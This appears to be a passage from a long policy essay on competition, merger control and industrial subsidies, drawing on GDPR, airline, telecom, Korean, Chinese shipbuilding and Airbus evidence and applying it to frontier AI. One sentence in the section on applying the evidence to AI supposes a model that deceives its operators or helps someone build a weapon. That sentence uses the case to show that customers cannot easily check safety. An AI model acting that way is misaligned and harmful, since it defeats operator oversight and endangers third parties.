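If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A $2 million compliance bill is less than 1.5 per cent of that, so reducing it would probably create few new frontier developers. Cheaper compliance matters more to companies that build applications or small models.

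### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits how firms collect and share personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied what happened next to the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which suppliers each site contacted, once just before the law took effect and 13 times afterwards, until early December.

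Within a week the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Small suppliers lost more than large ones, and the HHI for the whole market rose by 17 per cent. The table gives the HHI for the whole market and for two of its parts.

| Market | Just before the law | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |

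The low overall figures reflect a broad market in which each site uses many suppliers at once. In visitor statistics the index rose by 239 points, more than twice the increase at which American agencies presume a merger unlawful in a highly concentrated market. By December most of the effect had gone, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated than before. (The set of sites varied slightly between visits, so that percentage uses a baseline of 345.)

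Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the overall index would have fallen from 46 to 43. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

The study is better evidence for the first week than for the months that followed. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law also affected how sites outside Europe treated European visitors. Sites had been adding suppliers for years and might have kept doing so anyway. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the recovery may have happened because websites stopped worrying about enforcement.

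The mechanism also differs from the worked example. Small suppliers lost their customers, perhaps because a well-known supplier seemed better or legally safer, rather than closing because they couldn't afford to comply. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital's lawyers approved only the two or three developers they had heard of. A threshold that exempted small developers from the law would not prevent this, and might even make them look riskier.

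### Buying and excluding rivals

Merger control exists largely to stop leading firms from buying their challengers, so relaxing it can reduce the number of competitors. Suppose a leading firm would earn $100 million a month alone, but only $35 million if it shared the market with a challenger that also earned $35 million. The challenger's business is worth $35 million a month to its owners and $65 million to the leader, since buying it restores the full $100 million. Any price in between benefits both sides at customers' expense.

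Some founders, however, start companies hoping to sell them. A strict ban on acquisitions by leading firms could therefore discourage entry, particularly where a newcomer has little chance of surviving alone.

**Airlines after 1978.** From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In forty years it admitted no new company to the group of major carriers. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls. New airlines such as Midway and People Express appeared, and Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, expanded into other states. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under regulation.

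After airline deregulation, concentration first fell slightly and then rose. Severin Borenstein's *The Evolution of U.S. Airline Competition* (1992) reports that the four largest airlines had about 56 per cent of domestic traffic in 1977, 54 per cent in 1982 and 65 per cent in 1987. A wave of mergers took place between 1982 and 1987. The Department of Transportation, which then reviewed airline mergers, allowed Northwest to buy Republic and TWA to buy Ozark in 1986, over the Justice Department's objections. In each case the two airlines competed at the same hub.

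E. Han Kim and Vijay Singal's *Mergers and Market Power* (1993) studied 14 airline mergers between 1985 and 1988 and found that the merging airlines' fares rose by more than nine per cent relative to fares on routes the mergers did not affect. Large airlines could also exclude rivals without buying them. American and United owned the computer systems that travel agents used for bookings, and these listed their owners' flights first until regulators banned the practice in 1984. A second merger wave, from 2008 to 2013, left four airlines with about 80 per cent of domestic traffic.

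**Telecommunications after 1996.** The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. Seven regional companies had dominated it since the breakup of the Bell System. The Act removed barriers to entry but also required the regional companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. The newcomers' share of local lines grew from almost nothing to nearly a fifth by 2005, although many of them went bankrupt. The monthly charge for a basic home line did not fall, but the price of a long-distance minute fell by about half in a decade, partly because regulators had cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones.

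By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three. If the firms had been of equal size, the national HHI would have risen from 1,429 to 3,333. Most households still had as many local telephone companies to choose from, because the merging firms served different regions, but they lost the chance that a neighbouring company would enter their market. Soon after a court ruling led regulators to withdraw much of the duty to lease lines to competitors, two of the regional companies also bought AT&T and MCI, long-distance firms that had used leased lines to compete for local customers.

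### Was it deregulation or lax merger review?

The timing in airlines suggests that free entry and mergers had different effects. Concentration dipped when entry was free and the large mergers had not yet happened, then rose with the mergers. The 1978 deregulation law did not require anyone to approve Northwest's purchase of Republic. A stricter reviewer could have blocked the deal while keeping routes open to new competitors.

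Radio is a useful comparison because the 1996 Act did little to the industry except relax limits on ownership. It abolished the national cap on how many stations a company could own and raised the local caps. Six years later there were slightly more stations but about a third fewer owners, and Clear Channel had grown from some 40 stations to more than 1,200.

Economists still dispute how much of the later concentration strict merger review could have prevented. Many of the new airlines were losing money, and People Express was close to bankruptcy when a larger company bought it, so some would have disappeared even under strict review. Mergers may improve service by connecting more cities through one network. Dennis Carlton, Mark Israel and colleagues (2019), in *Are Legacy Airline Mergers Pro- or Anti-Competitive?*, examined three mergers of large airlines between 2008 and 2013 and found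 more flights and passengers without a clear rise in fares. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Singal's result, unless the later mergers involved less overlap or faced better low-cost competitors.

Some people credit the leasing rule in telecommunications with creating competition, while others think it discouraged both incumbents and newcomers from building networks. Cable companies, which already had their own lines, lasted longer as competitors for home customers than the firms that relied on leasing.

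Airline deregulation brought in new firms because it ended a ban on entry, but American AI developers have never needed a licence to start. Repealing a reporting duty therefore adds far less competition than opening a closed route. The airline mergers match AI more closely, since leading AI firms have both the money to buy challengers and a reason to do it.

### US AI policy since 2025

Washington has mostly tried to loosen product rules in AI. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech’s AI race is becoming a race for monopoly*, an opinion piece otherwise hostile to the administration's policy, accepts that fifty incompatible state regimes are a real problem, but argues that they do not justify leaving the market's structure to the companies that finance its infrastructure.

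**Past enforcement.** The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC actions that might unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC enforces both consumer protection and competition law, so the effect on competition depends on which cases it reopens. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 consumer protection order against Rytr, a small company whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. That decision helped a small firm, but cancelling a merger settlement would more likely help a large one.

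**State laws.** In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump argued that differing state laws make compliance "more challenging, particularly for start-ups". This fixed-cost argument has force where state laws differ and apply to small firms. It is weaker for the best-known law on frontier models, California's SB 53, which reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so overriding it would mainly save money for the leading developers.

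A president cannot repeal state laws by decree, so the order relies on indirect pressure. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, which JD Supra's *March 2026* estimates at about $21 billion in total. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

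Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that agencies were behind schedule. The FTC, whose statement was due on 11 March, promised it "very soon". By June, states were regulating AI more, not less, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The courts have not yet helped much either. Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department backed the suit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling does little to settle whether such laws are constitutional. xAI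 has appealed.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their fraud laws, their zoning powers and their power to protect children and consumers, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The White House also opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). One recommendation in the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would give small firms grants, tax incentives and technical assistance. But this support is for using AI tools, so much of the money could go to the leading developers.

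The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader moratorium on state AI laws from an earlier package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The proposals since then offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's threshold for large developers is $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same effort. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, but would preserve general laws and protections for minors.

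In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The table groups the measures by the kind of rule they change.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Likely effect on concentration | Latest known status |
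|---|---|---|---|
| Review of FTC actions | Product so far; competition if it reaches antitrust cases | Slightly down so far; up if it reaches antitrust cases | Rytr order cancelled, December 2025 |
| December 2025 order | Product | Slightly down where state laws cover small firms, otherwise little | Deadlines missed by April 2026; Minnesota law still in force in September |
| March 2026 recommendations | Product, plus small subsidies | Slightly down for applications, little at the frontier | Proposals to Congress |
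| FRONTIER Act | Product | Slightly down from tiers; up if suspensions hit small developers | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Product | Unclear; up if approval is slow or costly | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

Lighter merger filings and narrower document demands relaxed merger control in 2026. These changes are more likely to reduce the number of competitors than any measure in the table, none of which is designed to relax merger control.

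The power to block models could matter more than the paperwork. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days after a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days after a full finding. Google could rely on advertising revenue during a suspension, while a start-up with one model would have nothing to sell. The bill limits the risk to developers by requiring written reasons and giving them access to a hearing and the courts.

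An informal system would lack those protections. In September 2026 a nonprofit watchdog sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. If officials do review models by unpublished criteria, developers that already work with those officials have a better idea of what will pass, and a newcomer could spend $140 million on a model before learning whether it will pass.

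## Measured effects of subsidies to chosen firms and industries

The effect of a subsidy is hard to measure because governments do not choose at random whom to help, which economists call the selection problem. Suppose a ministry supports ten firms, and their sales then grow by 12 per cent a year while other firms' sales grow by 5 per cent. The seven-point gap is the effect of the subsidy only if the supported firms would otherwise have grown by 5 per cent too. The subsidy added just two points if the ministry picked firms that would have grown by 10 per cent anyway, and 15 points if it rescued firms that would otherwise have shrunk by 3 per cent.

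Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, found that a disproportionate amount of Japanese support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors with decreasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs less than doubles the output. They found no evidence that the support raised productivity. These findings are evidence against the view that Japanese officials were good at identifying the industries of the future. They are weaker evidence that the support failed, because if a government supports declining industries, subsidies will coincide with slow growth even if they help. Later studies of South Korea and China do more to estimate what would have happened without the support.

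### South Korea's drive into heavy industry

In 1969 President Nixon declared that America's Asian allies should take the main responsibility for their own defence, and by early 1971 he had withdrawn a third of the American soldiers in South Korea, which had no arms industry of its own. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government announced the Heavy and Chemical Industry Drive, which favoured steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. After Park's assassination in 1979, his successors dismantled it. The timing helps researchers measure the drive's effects because it began and ended for political reasons, rather than because of how the chosen industries were performing.

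The South Korean government's main tool was cheap credit. It controlled the commercial banks, decided which firms could borrow abroad, and guaranteed their foreign loans. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) uses 369 of these loan contracts, collected from the national archives. The loans totalled $18.7 billion in 2015 dollars, or 17 per cent of the country's GDP in 1972, but only about nine per cent of the firms in the data received one. After inflation, the borrowers paid about one per cent interest, while unofficial domestic lenders charged roughly 15 to 25 per cent.

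*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) compares the industries favoured in South Korea's heavy-industry drive, which began in 1973, with the rest of the country's manufacturing in each year from 1967 to 1986. If the two groups moved together before 1973 and diverged afterwards, the drive is a likely cause. The favoured industries' output grew by more than 100 per cent relative to the others, and their output per worker was eventually more than 15 per cent higher. They were also ten percentage points more likely to become one of the country's export specialities. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and similar inputs from them expanded too. A worldwide boom in heavy industry could have produced a similar pattern, so Lane also compares South Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

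Some of these effects appeared only after the drive ended. An evaluation in 1976 would have missed much of the gain in exports, and a government that reviews its chosen firms every six months may also miss later gains.

Choi and Levchenko follow individual firms for much longer. The government concentrated on nine regions in the southeast, which lets them compare firms by both region and industry. Neither comparison is enough alone, because heavy industry may have grown faster than light industry everywhere, and the southeast may have grown faster than other regions in every industry. But suppose heavy-industry firms outgrew light-industry firms by five percentage points in the southeast and by only two elsewhere. The extra three points would be a reasonable estimate of what the drive added. Choi and Levchenko use this kind of gap to estimate the effect of the credit itself.

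They find that doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s added 8.3 percentage points to its sales growth between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. The annual effect is small, but it lasted decades beyond the average loan, which had to be repaid within six years. The subsidised firms also became more productive, and their markups (the gap between price and cost) were no higher in the long run, which suggests that they grew by improving rather than by gaining market power.

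Choi and Levchenko attribute the result to learning by doing, in which a firm gets better at making something by making more of it. South Korean firms had been unable to borrow enough to produce more, and the cheap loans let them do so. In their model of the economy, the country's welfare would have been three to four per cent lower without the drive, and learning accounts for 60 to 75 per cent of the benefit.

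The long-run estimate has two weaknesses. Once Choi and Levchenko allow for the influence of subsidised neighbours, the link between region, industry and credit becomes statistically weak, although tests designed for weak links still rule out a zero effect. Their method also needs sales figures from both ends of the period, so it leaves out firms that closed in between. If subsidised firms failed more often than others, leaving out the closed firms would make the policy look better than it was.

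The choice of industries may also have depended on their prospects. Lane stresses the military motive and points out that the World Bank had concluded in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. But Munseob Lee, an economist who has studied the same drive, writes for the Korea Economic Institute that the main aim was to repeat Japan's success in moving from light to heavy industry. Lane agrees that Japan served as a blueprint. If planners chose industries that had already flourished in a similar country, some of the later growth might have come anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

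### Faster growth without higher productivity

Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, reach a less favourable conclusion about the favoured industries. Output grew much faster there than elsewhere, but so did the use of labour, capital and other inputs. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, did not grow faster. They attribute this to misallocation, meaning that too many resources went to plants that used them badly. Misallocation was worst among new plants.

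A subsidy can make every plant in an industry more productive and still lower the industry's average productivity if it shifts inputs to the less productive plants. In a hypothetical industry with two plants, the better plant makes two units of output from each unit of input and the worse plant makes one. The better plant starts with 70 per cent of the inputs, so the industry averages 1.7 units of output per unit of input. A subsidy then helps both plants become ten per cent more productive, but it also draws inputs to the worse plant until each has half. The average falls to 1.65.

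This makes the South Korean studies easier to reconcile. Subsidised firms could have improved, as Choi and Levchenko find, while their industries as a whole did no better than others, as Kim and colleagues find. Lane's 15 per cent gain is in output per worker, which rises when workers get more machinery, even if the machinery was a poor use of money. Disagreement remains over the net benefit. Choi and Levchenko argue that their model includes the cost of misallocation because they know which firms received credit, but their result depends on how strong learning by doing was.

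Kim and colleagues find that South Korean plants in the industries and regions favoured by the drive also became larger, mainly because large new ones opened. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) write in *Industrial Policy Implementation* that support for heavy industry contributed to the dominance of the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates such as Hyundai and Samsung. Choi and Levchenko still find an effect of credit when they control for membership of a leading chaebol.

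South Korea then spent decades trying to restrain these groups. It passed a competition law in 1980 and tightened it in 1986 to limit shareholdings between companies in the same group. The chaebol kept expanding on borrowed money until the financial crisis of 1997, and Daewoo, one of the largest, collapsed two years later. The survivors include some of the world's most successful manufacturers. According to a column on VoxDev, a website about development economics, rules that hold back productive national champions can hurt long-run growth. That may be true of their factories, but a conglomerate that is efficient abroad can still have too much influence over banks and politicians at home, which the productivity studies do not measure.

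### The case for spreading support

Between 1998 and 2007, the share of Chinese manufacturers receiving a subsidy varied between about 9 and 15 per cent. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) used data on all medium-sized and large manufacturers to test whether it mattered how the money was divided. They excluded firms with foreign owners or majority state ownership, leaving more than a million yearly observations.

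The measure works like the HHI, but uses firms' shares of subsidies instead of sales. For each industry in each city, it equals one minus the sum of the squared shares. It is zero if one firm gets all the subsidies, 0.75 if four firms get a quarter each, and approaches one as more firms share the money equally.

A firm might attract subsidies because it is successful, so Aghion and colleagues exclude each firm's own subsidy from the calculation. They compare each firm with itself in other years to test whether it became more productive when subsidies to the other firms around it were more evenly spread.

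Moving from complete concentration of subsidies to complete dispersion raised productivity by three to four percentage points. The average industry already scored 0.57 on a dispersion scale from 0 to 1, so a typical industry that spread its subsidies perfectly could expect a gain of only one to two points. For tax holidays, the estimated gain from complete dispersion was larger, at about nine to ten points over the full range. The estimated effect of subsidies was about three times as large when the calculation gave more weight to those for young firms, but it did not increase when big firms got more weight.

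The explanation is that firms innovate to escape close rivals. Without state support, two strong firms may settle in different markets where neither faces much competition. If the state makes the same market attractive to both, each has to improve to stay ahead. A subsidy for only one of them would not have this effect. The Chinese data also fit the earlier work by Aghion that Goldstein and Salib use to defend a little market power in AI.

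The paper has weaker evidence for its other main claim, that support works better in industries that are already competitive. The estimate for subsidies is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. For tax holidays, the published coefficient is negative but the text describes a gain, so the result is hard to interpret. Even the result on spreading subsidies may partly reflect other changes. A city that starts to share out its subsidies more fairly may also be cutting corruption or improving its courts, and leaving out a firm's own subsidy does not remove the influence of those changes.

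### The case for efficient firms

In 2000 China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. Its government then declared shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years the country had overtaken Japan and South Korea.

Nobody publishes a full account of the subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them. They used data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards to estimate what it cost to build ships, expand a yard or open a new one. When Chinese yards suddenly built and invested more than the prices of ships and steel could justify, they counted the difference as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry up to 2050 with and without each kind of support. Their method deals with selection by modelling each yard's decisions, so the results depend on how accurate the model is.

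China spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on shipbuilding between 2006 and 2013. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and faster licensing, made up 431 billion. Production subsidies, such as cheap steel and loans for buyers, cost 156 billion, and investment subsidies cost 37 billion. The table shows how much the lifetime profits of Chinese yards rose for every 100 yuan of support. Each group of rows uses different assumptions about timing and demand, so comparisons are fairest within a group.

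| Simulated policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| **One kind of subsidy or all three** | |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| All three, as in China | 18 |
| **Production and investment subsidies after 2013** | |
| For every yard | 37 |
| For the 56 most profitable yards | 71 |
| **The same total budget, without entry subsidies** | |
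| Permanent | 47 |
| Temporary | 55 |
| Temporary and only for efficient yards | 75 |

Entry subsidies did badly because they attracted small yards with high costs. About 143 yards opened between 2006 and 2013, compared with 64 in the simulation without support. Many of the new yards stood idle after ship prices collapsed in 2008 but still had to pay their fixed costs. Concentration in Chinese shipbuilding, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), fell from 1,200 in 2004 to below 500 in 2013, which would have looked like a success to an official who considered only concentration.

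In 2009 the government stopped approving new yards, and from 2014 it gave priority to a "White List" of about 60 approved firms. Barwick and colleagues used their model to draw up an ideal list, and the 71 in the table applies to that list rather than the government's. They could match 56 firms on the government's list to their data, and only 31 of those were on the ideal list. State-owned firms made up 65 per cent of the government's list and 55 per cent of the ideal one. Barwick and colleagues suggest that officials lacked information or that interest groups had captured the process. Officials may also have had a goal that the model leaves out, since several state-owned yards build warships as well as cargo ships.

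Every figure in the table is below 100, so even the best policy cost more than the yards gained from it. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market from about 29 to 42 per cent, but 70 per cent of the extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. Shipowners, most of them foreign, gained from lower prices. More ships also made freight cheaper, which Barwick and colleagues estimate added $144 billion a year to China's trade. They do not calculate how much of that was a net benefit to China.

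### Why the results point in different directions

The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things. Aghion and colleagues measure productivity and leave out the cost of the subsidies, while Barwick and colleagues compare that cost with the profits the subsidies produced. A policy could make many firms slightly more productive and still cost more than the gains are worth.

The young firms in Aghion's data had already grown to at least medium size and were generally more productive than older ones, whereas many of the new shipyards would never have opened without help. Supporting young firms that have shown they can compete is quite different from paying anyone to start one. Misallocation among new plants in South Korea also supports this distinction.

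Support was concentrated on efficient firms, but not on just one or two national champions. If 56 yards shared a market equally, its HHI would be only 179. Neither Chinese study tests what happens when a state gives most of its support to two firms in an industry with five serious competitors.

In their review *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik argue that older research often mistook correlation for cause, as in the Japanese case. They find newer studies on the whole more favourable to industrial policy, though the effects depend heavily on context. Lane's own South Korean study is part of that newer evidence, so the review is not fully independent. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur are less positive in *Industrial Policy*, where they describe the European, Japanese, South Korean and Chinese shipbuilding programmes as a mixed success, sometimes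 even when judged by growth alone.

There is more agreement that governments need to be able to end support. Barwick and colleagues cite Rodrik's earlier observation that East Asian governments often withdrew support from firms that performed badly, while Latin American governments had no good way to do so. In their own simulations, support works better when it ends after three to five years. Few governments end it on purpose, and South Korea's drive ended only because its president was assassinated.

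### How far the evidence applies to AI

South Korean planners knew roughly what they wanted to build because Japan had already built it. The main types of Chinese cargo ship used decades-old technology, and Barwick and colleagues found no learning by doing in their production. A government that backs the leading AI developer can't learn from another country's example which research method will produce the next advance, or whether the firm it has chosen is pursuing the right one.

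The evidence therefore applies better to countries that are trying to catch up, such as South Korea with its current AI contest, than to the United States. Even for them the comparison is limited, because a steelworks could sell ordinary steel for decades after it opened, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. A country that takes three years to reach today's frontier will have a cheap, useful model but may not lead in anything.

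Export markets helped governments to judge their chosen firms. A Greek shipowner buying from South Korea had no need to please the government in Seoul, and would buy elsewhere if a ship was late or too expensive. AI developers face some of this pressure, because customers around the world compare their models and many can switch quickly. A government could tie its support to foreign sales, which would give it some evidence of how well the firms perform.

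A government that tied support to sales would learn much less about a model's safety than about its usefulness. A business can find out in a week whether a model writes working code, but it can't easily find out whether the model would deceive its operators in a rare situation or help a stranger build a weapon. Few customers or officials have the skills to check, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Such support could therefore reward a developer for releasing a model before testing it properly.

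The case for cheap credit is also weaker for today's leading AI firms. South Korean firms could not finance their own expansion, whereas Anthropic had ample cash and credit even before it listed its shares. A promising new developer without famous backers is more like a South Korean manufacturer in 1973. If learning by doing matters as much in AI as Choi and Levchenko think it did in heavy industry, their argument supports helping such a developer, provided it has shown it can use the money well.

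The return on subsidies also depends on when they are paid. In the shipbuilding simulations, subsidies for production and investment returned 38 yuan for every 100 spent when the government paid them during the boom of 2006 to 2008, and 70 when it paid a similar total during the slump that followed. Expansion costs more when yards are already busy. AI has also been in a boom, with chip rental prices rising in 2026, so public money spent on chips may mostly push up their price.

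The United States uses some of the same tools for data centres that China used for shipbuilding, but they work differently. Cheap land and quick licences drew about 80 extra shipyards, most of them small, into China's industry. Faster US permits for data centres go mainly to very large projects, so they are more likely to help the few companies that can already build on that scale than to repeat China's mistake of attracting too many weak entrants.

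Aghion and colleagues, who argue for spreading support across firms, think this worked in China partly because the domestic market was large enough for several firms to produce efficiently. In a smaller economy, they suggest, firms can grow large and still face competition if they have to sell abroad. Frontier AI may be so expensive to develop that even the American market is too small for several efficient developers. Supporters of a few strong firms would then be right that a budget spread over many developers produces no leader, but giving it all to one would remove the pressure to improve.

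The largest gap in the evidence concerns market power. The world HHI for shipbuilding ranged from 230 to 720, and the return on China's subsidies hardly changed when Barwick and colleagues assumed that no yard could influence prices. Business spending on AI models is several times more concentrated than shipbuilding. A subsidy that helps a domestic AI firm take customers from foreign rivals could earn the country much larger profits than shipbuilding did, but domestic customers might pay the same high prices as foreign ones. Choi and Levchenko's finding on markups is somewhat reassuring, although South Korean exporters faced strong competitors in almost every market they entered.

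Even with better data, the effects of AI subsidies will be hard to measure. The methods used for South Korea and China need hundreds of firms, some with support and some without, and there are perhaps ten frontier AI developers. If a government keeps one team and narrowly rejects another, a single good hire could explain the difference in how they later perform. The histories of particular firms may therefore be the best evidence available on support for individual champions.

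## What became of earlier national champions

Governments have backed one or a few firms in radio, computers, airliners, weapons and spaceflight. These industries resemble frontier AI more closely than shipbuilding does, because development was expensive and few producers could survive. Each case below covers how many firms the government chose, who the customer was, what performance the government demanded, whether it could withdraw its support, and how concentrated the industry ended up.

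### Radio Corporation of America

In early 1919 General Electric (GE) was about to sell its long-distance radio transmitters to the British Marconi company, whose American subsidiary had dominated commercial radio in the United States before the war. US Navy officers did not want a foreign company to control American communications, and they persuaded GE to refuse. GE then bought the subsidiary and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of RCA's shares, and an admiral attended its board meetings on the government's behalf.

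Patents were holding the industry back. The best vacuum tubes, which amplified radio signals, combined inventions that belonged to different companies, and court rulings had barred each owner from selling the tubes without the other's consent. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T, the telephone company, to settle their differences. By mid-1921 RCA, GE, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit (which used radio to direct its banana ships) had licensed about 2,000 patents to one another and divided the business. GE and Westinghouse made radio sets, for example, and RCA sold them.

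Members of the pool could now legally build a good radio, but other companies still could not. Hundreds of small manufacturers built sets anyway once broadcasting became popular. From 1927 RCA offered the larger ones licences at 7.5 per cent of the price of each set, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. A manufacturer with $500,000 in sales would have paid 20 per cent, so the minimum burdened small firms as a fixed compliance cost would.

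The government had asked RCA for American ownership, but not for low prices or open licences. When RCA became powerful, the government had nothing to withdraw, since the patents were private property. The Justice Department therefore sued RCA and its main shareholders in May 1930. In a November 1932 settlement, GE and Westinghouse gave up their RCA shares, and the patent pool's members gave up their exclusive rights to each other's patents. RCA kept its factories, its patents and its broadcasting company, NBC, and later led the television industry too.

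The Navy may not have made radio more concentrated than it would otherwise have been. Marconi might well have dominated the American market if the sale had gone ahead, and GE and AT&T already held strong patents. The Navy more clearly affected the leading firm's nationality.

### Plan Calcul, Bull and ICL

France and Britain wanted rivals to IBM, the American company that sold more than half of the computers in much of western Europe. In 1964 GE took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker. Around the same time, Washington held up the export of an American supercomputer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which merged several smaller French firms into one company, CII, and gave it research money and preference in public orders.

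In 1968, Britain's Ministry of Technology arranged the merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL). The government put in £17 million, mostly as research grants, and took about a tenth of the shares. It also bought most of its large computers from ICL without asking for other bids.

Neither company sold enough computers to match IBM's spending on development. IBM spent about $5 billion on System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964, and could recover the money from customers around the world. CII built one of its first large machines to an American design, under licence. Public orders kept both companies in business, but officials who bought a computer to support its maker gave that maker little reason to improve.

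The two governments found it hard to stop funding their champions. France merged CII with Bull in 1976, nationalised the combined company in 1982, and was still putting in money in 1994, when the European Commission approved 11.1 billion francs of new capital. Britain gave ICL another £40 million in the early 1970s and guaranteed £200 million of its loans in 1981. By merging their domestic firms, both governments had left themselves no other one to support. The Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL in 1990. Bull later became part of the French company Atos, and in 2025 the French state agreed to buy back its supercomputer business.

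IBM also defeated companies that had no such support. GE sold its computer business in 1970 and RCA abandoned its own in 1971, although both were large firms based in the world's biggest market. ICL outlasted them and made a profit for much of the 1980s. It never caught up with IBM, but it did better than several of IBM's American competitors.

### Airbus

American firms also dominated the market for airliners. *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study from American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, puts Boeing's share of the world market in 1970 at 60 per cent and Douglas's at 26. The French, British and German governments began studying a large European airliner in 1965. In 1967 they agreed to pay the entire cost of developing it, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain pulled out in 1969, but France and Germany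 continued and set up Airbus in 1970.

Most later support was launch aid, a loan that the company repays from sales. Suppose governments lend $3 billion towards a new airliner and collect $6 million on each of the first 500 sold, which would repay the whole loan. If Airbus sells only 200, it repays $1.2 billion and owes nothing more. This limit on losses matters most to a newcomer, because Boeing could cover the loss on a failed model with profits from its other models, while Airbus at first had no other models.

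Launch aid couldn't make airlines buy the aircraft. European governments could press their national airlines to buy, but those airlines were too few to keep Airbus going. Airbus sold hardly any aircraft in 1976. The next year it lent four to Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, for six months, and Eastern then bought 23. Works in Progress calls this kind of attention to customers the biggest reason for the company's success.

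Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, put public support for Airbus since 1970 at $11 billion to $12 billion or more, with some American estimates as high as $20 billion. In a 2011 statement carried by Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, Boeing said that the World Trade Organization had found more than $20 billion in improper funding for Airbus and $2.7 billion for Boeing. Boeing was a party to the dispute, so its summary is not neutral, but even by its account both companies received public money.

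Damien Neven and Paul Seabright's *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995) simulated the industry with and without Airbus and estimated that Europe would earn a positive return on its investment, mostly because Airbus took profits from American manufacturers. Airlines gained less than one might expect from a new competitor, because without Airbus, McDonnell Douglas (as Douglas had become) would have been a stronger rival to Boeing.

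Airlines did benefit from the subsidies themselves. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004) examined a 1992 agreement in which the United States and Europe limited support for aircraft makers, and found that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 per cent afterwards, which is consistent with a five per cent increase in the firms' marginal costs. European taxpayers had therefore been paying to make aircraft slightly cheaper everywhere, including in the United States.

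Irwin and Pavcnik also predicted that the A380, a very large airliner Airbus was then developing with launch aid, could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from Boeing's 747, but even more from Airbus's own large aircraft. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering only 251. The governments had supported Airbus successfully for three decades but misjudged this model.

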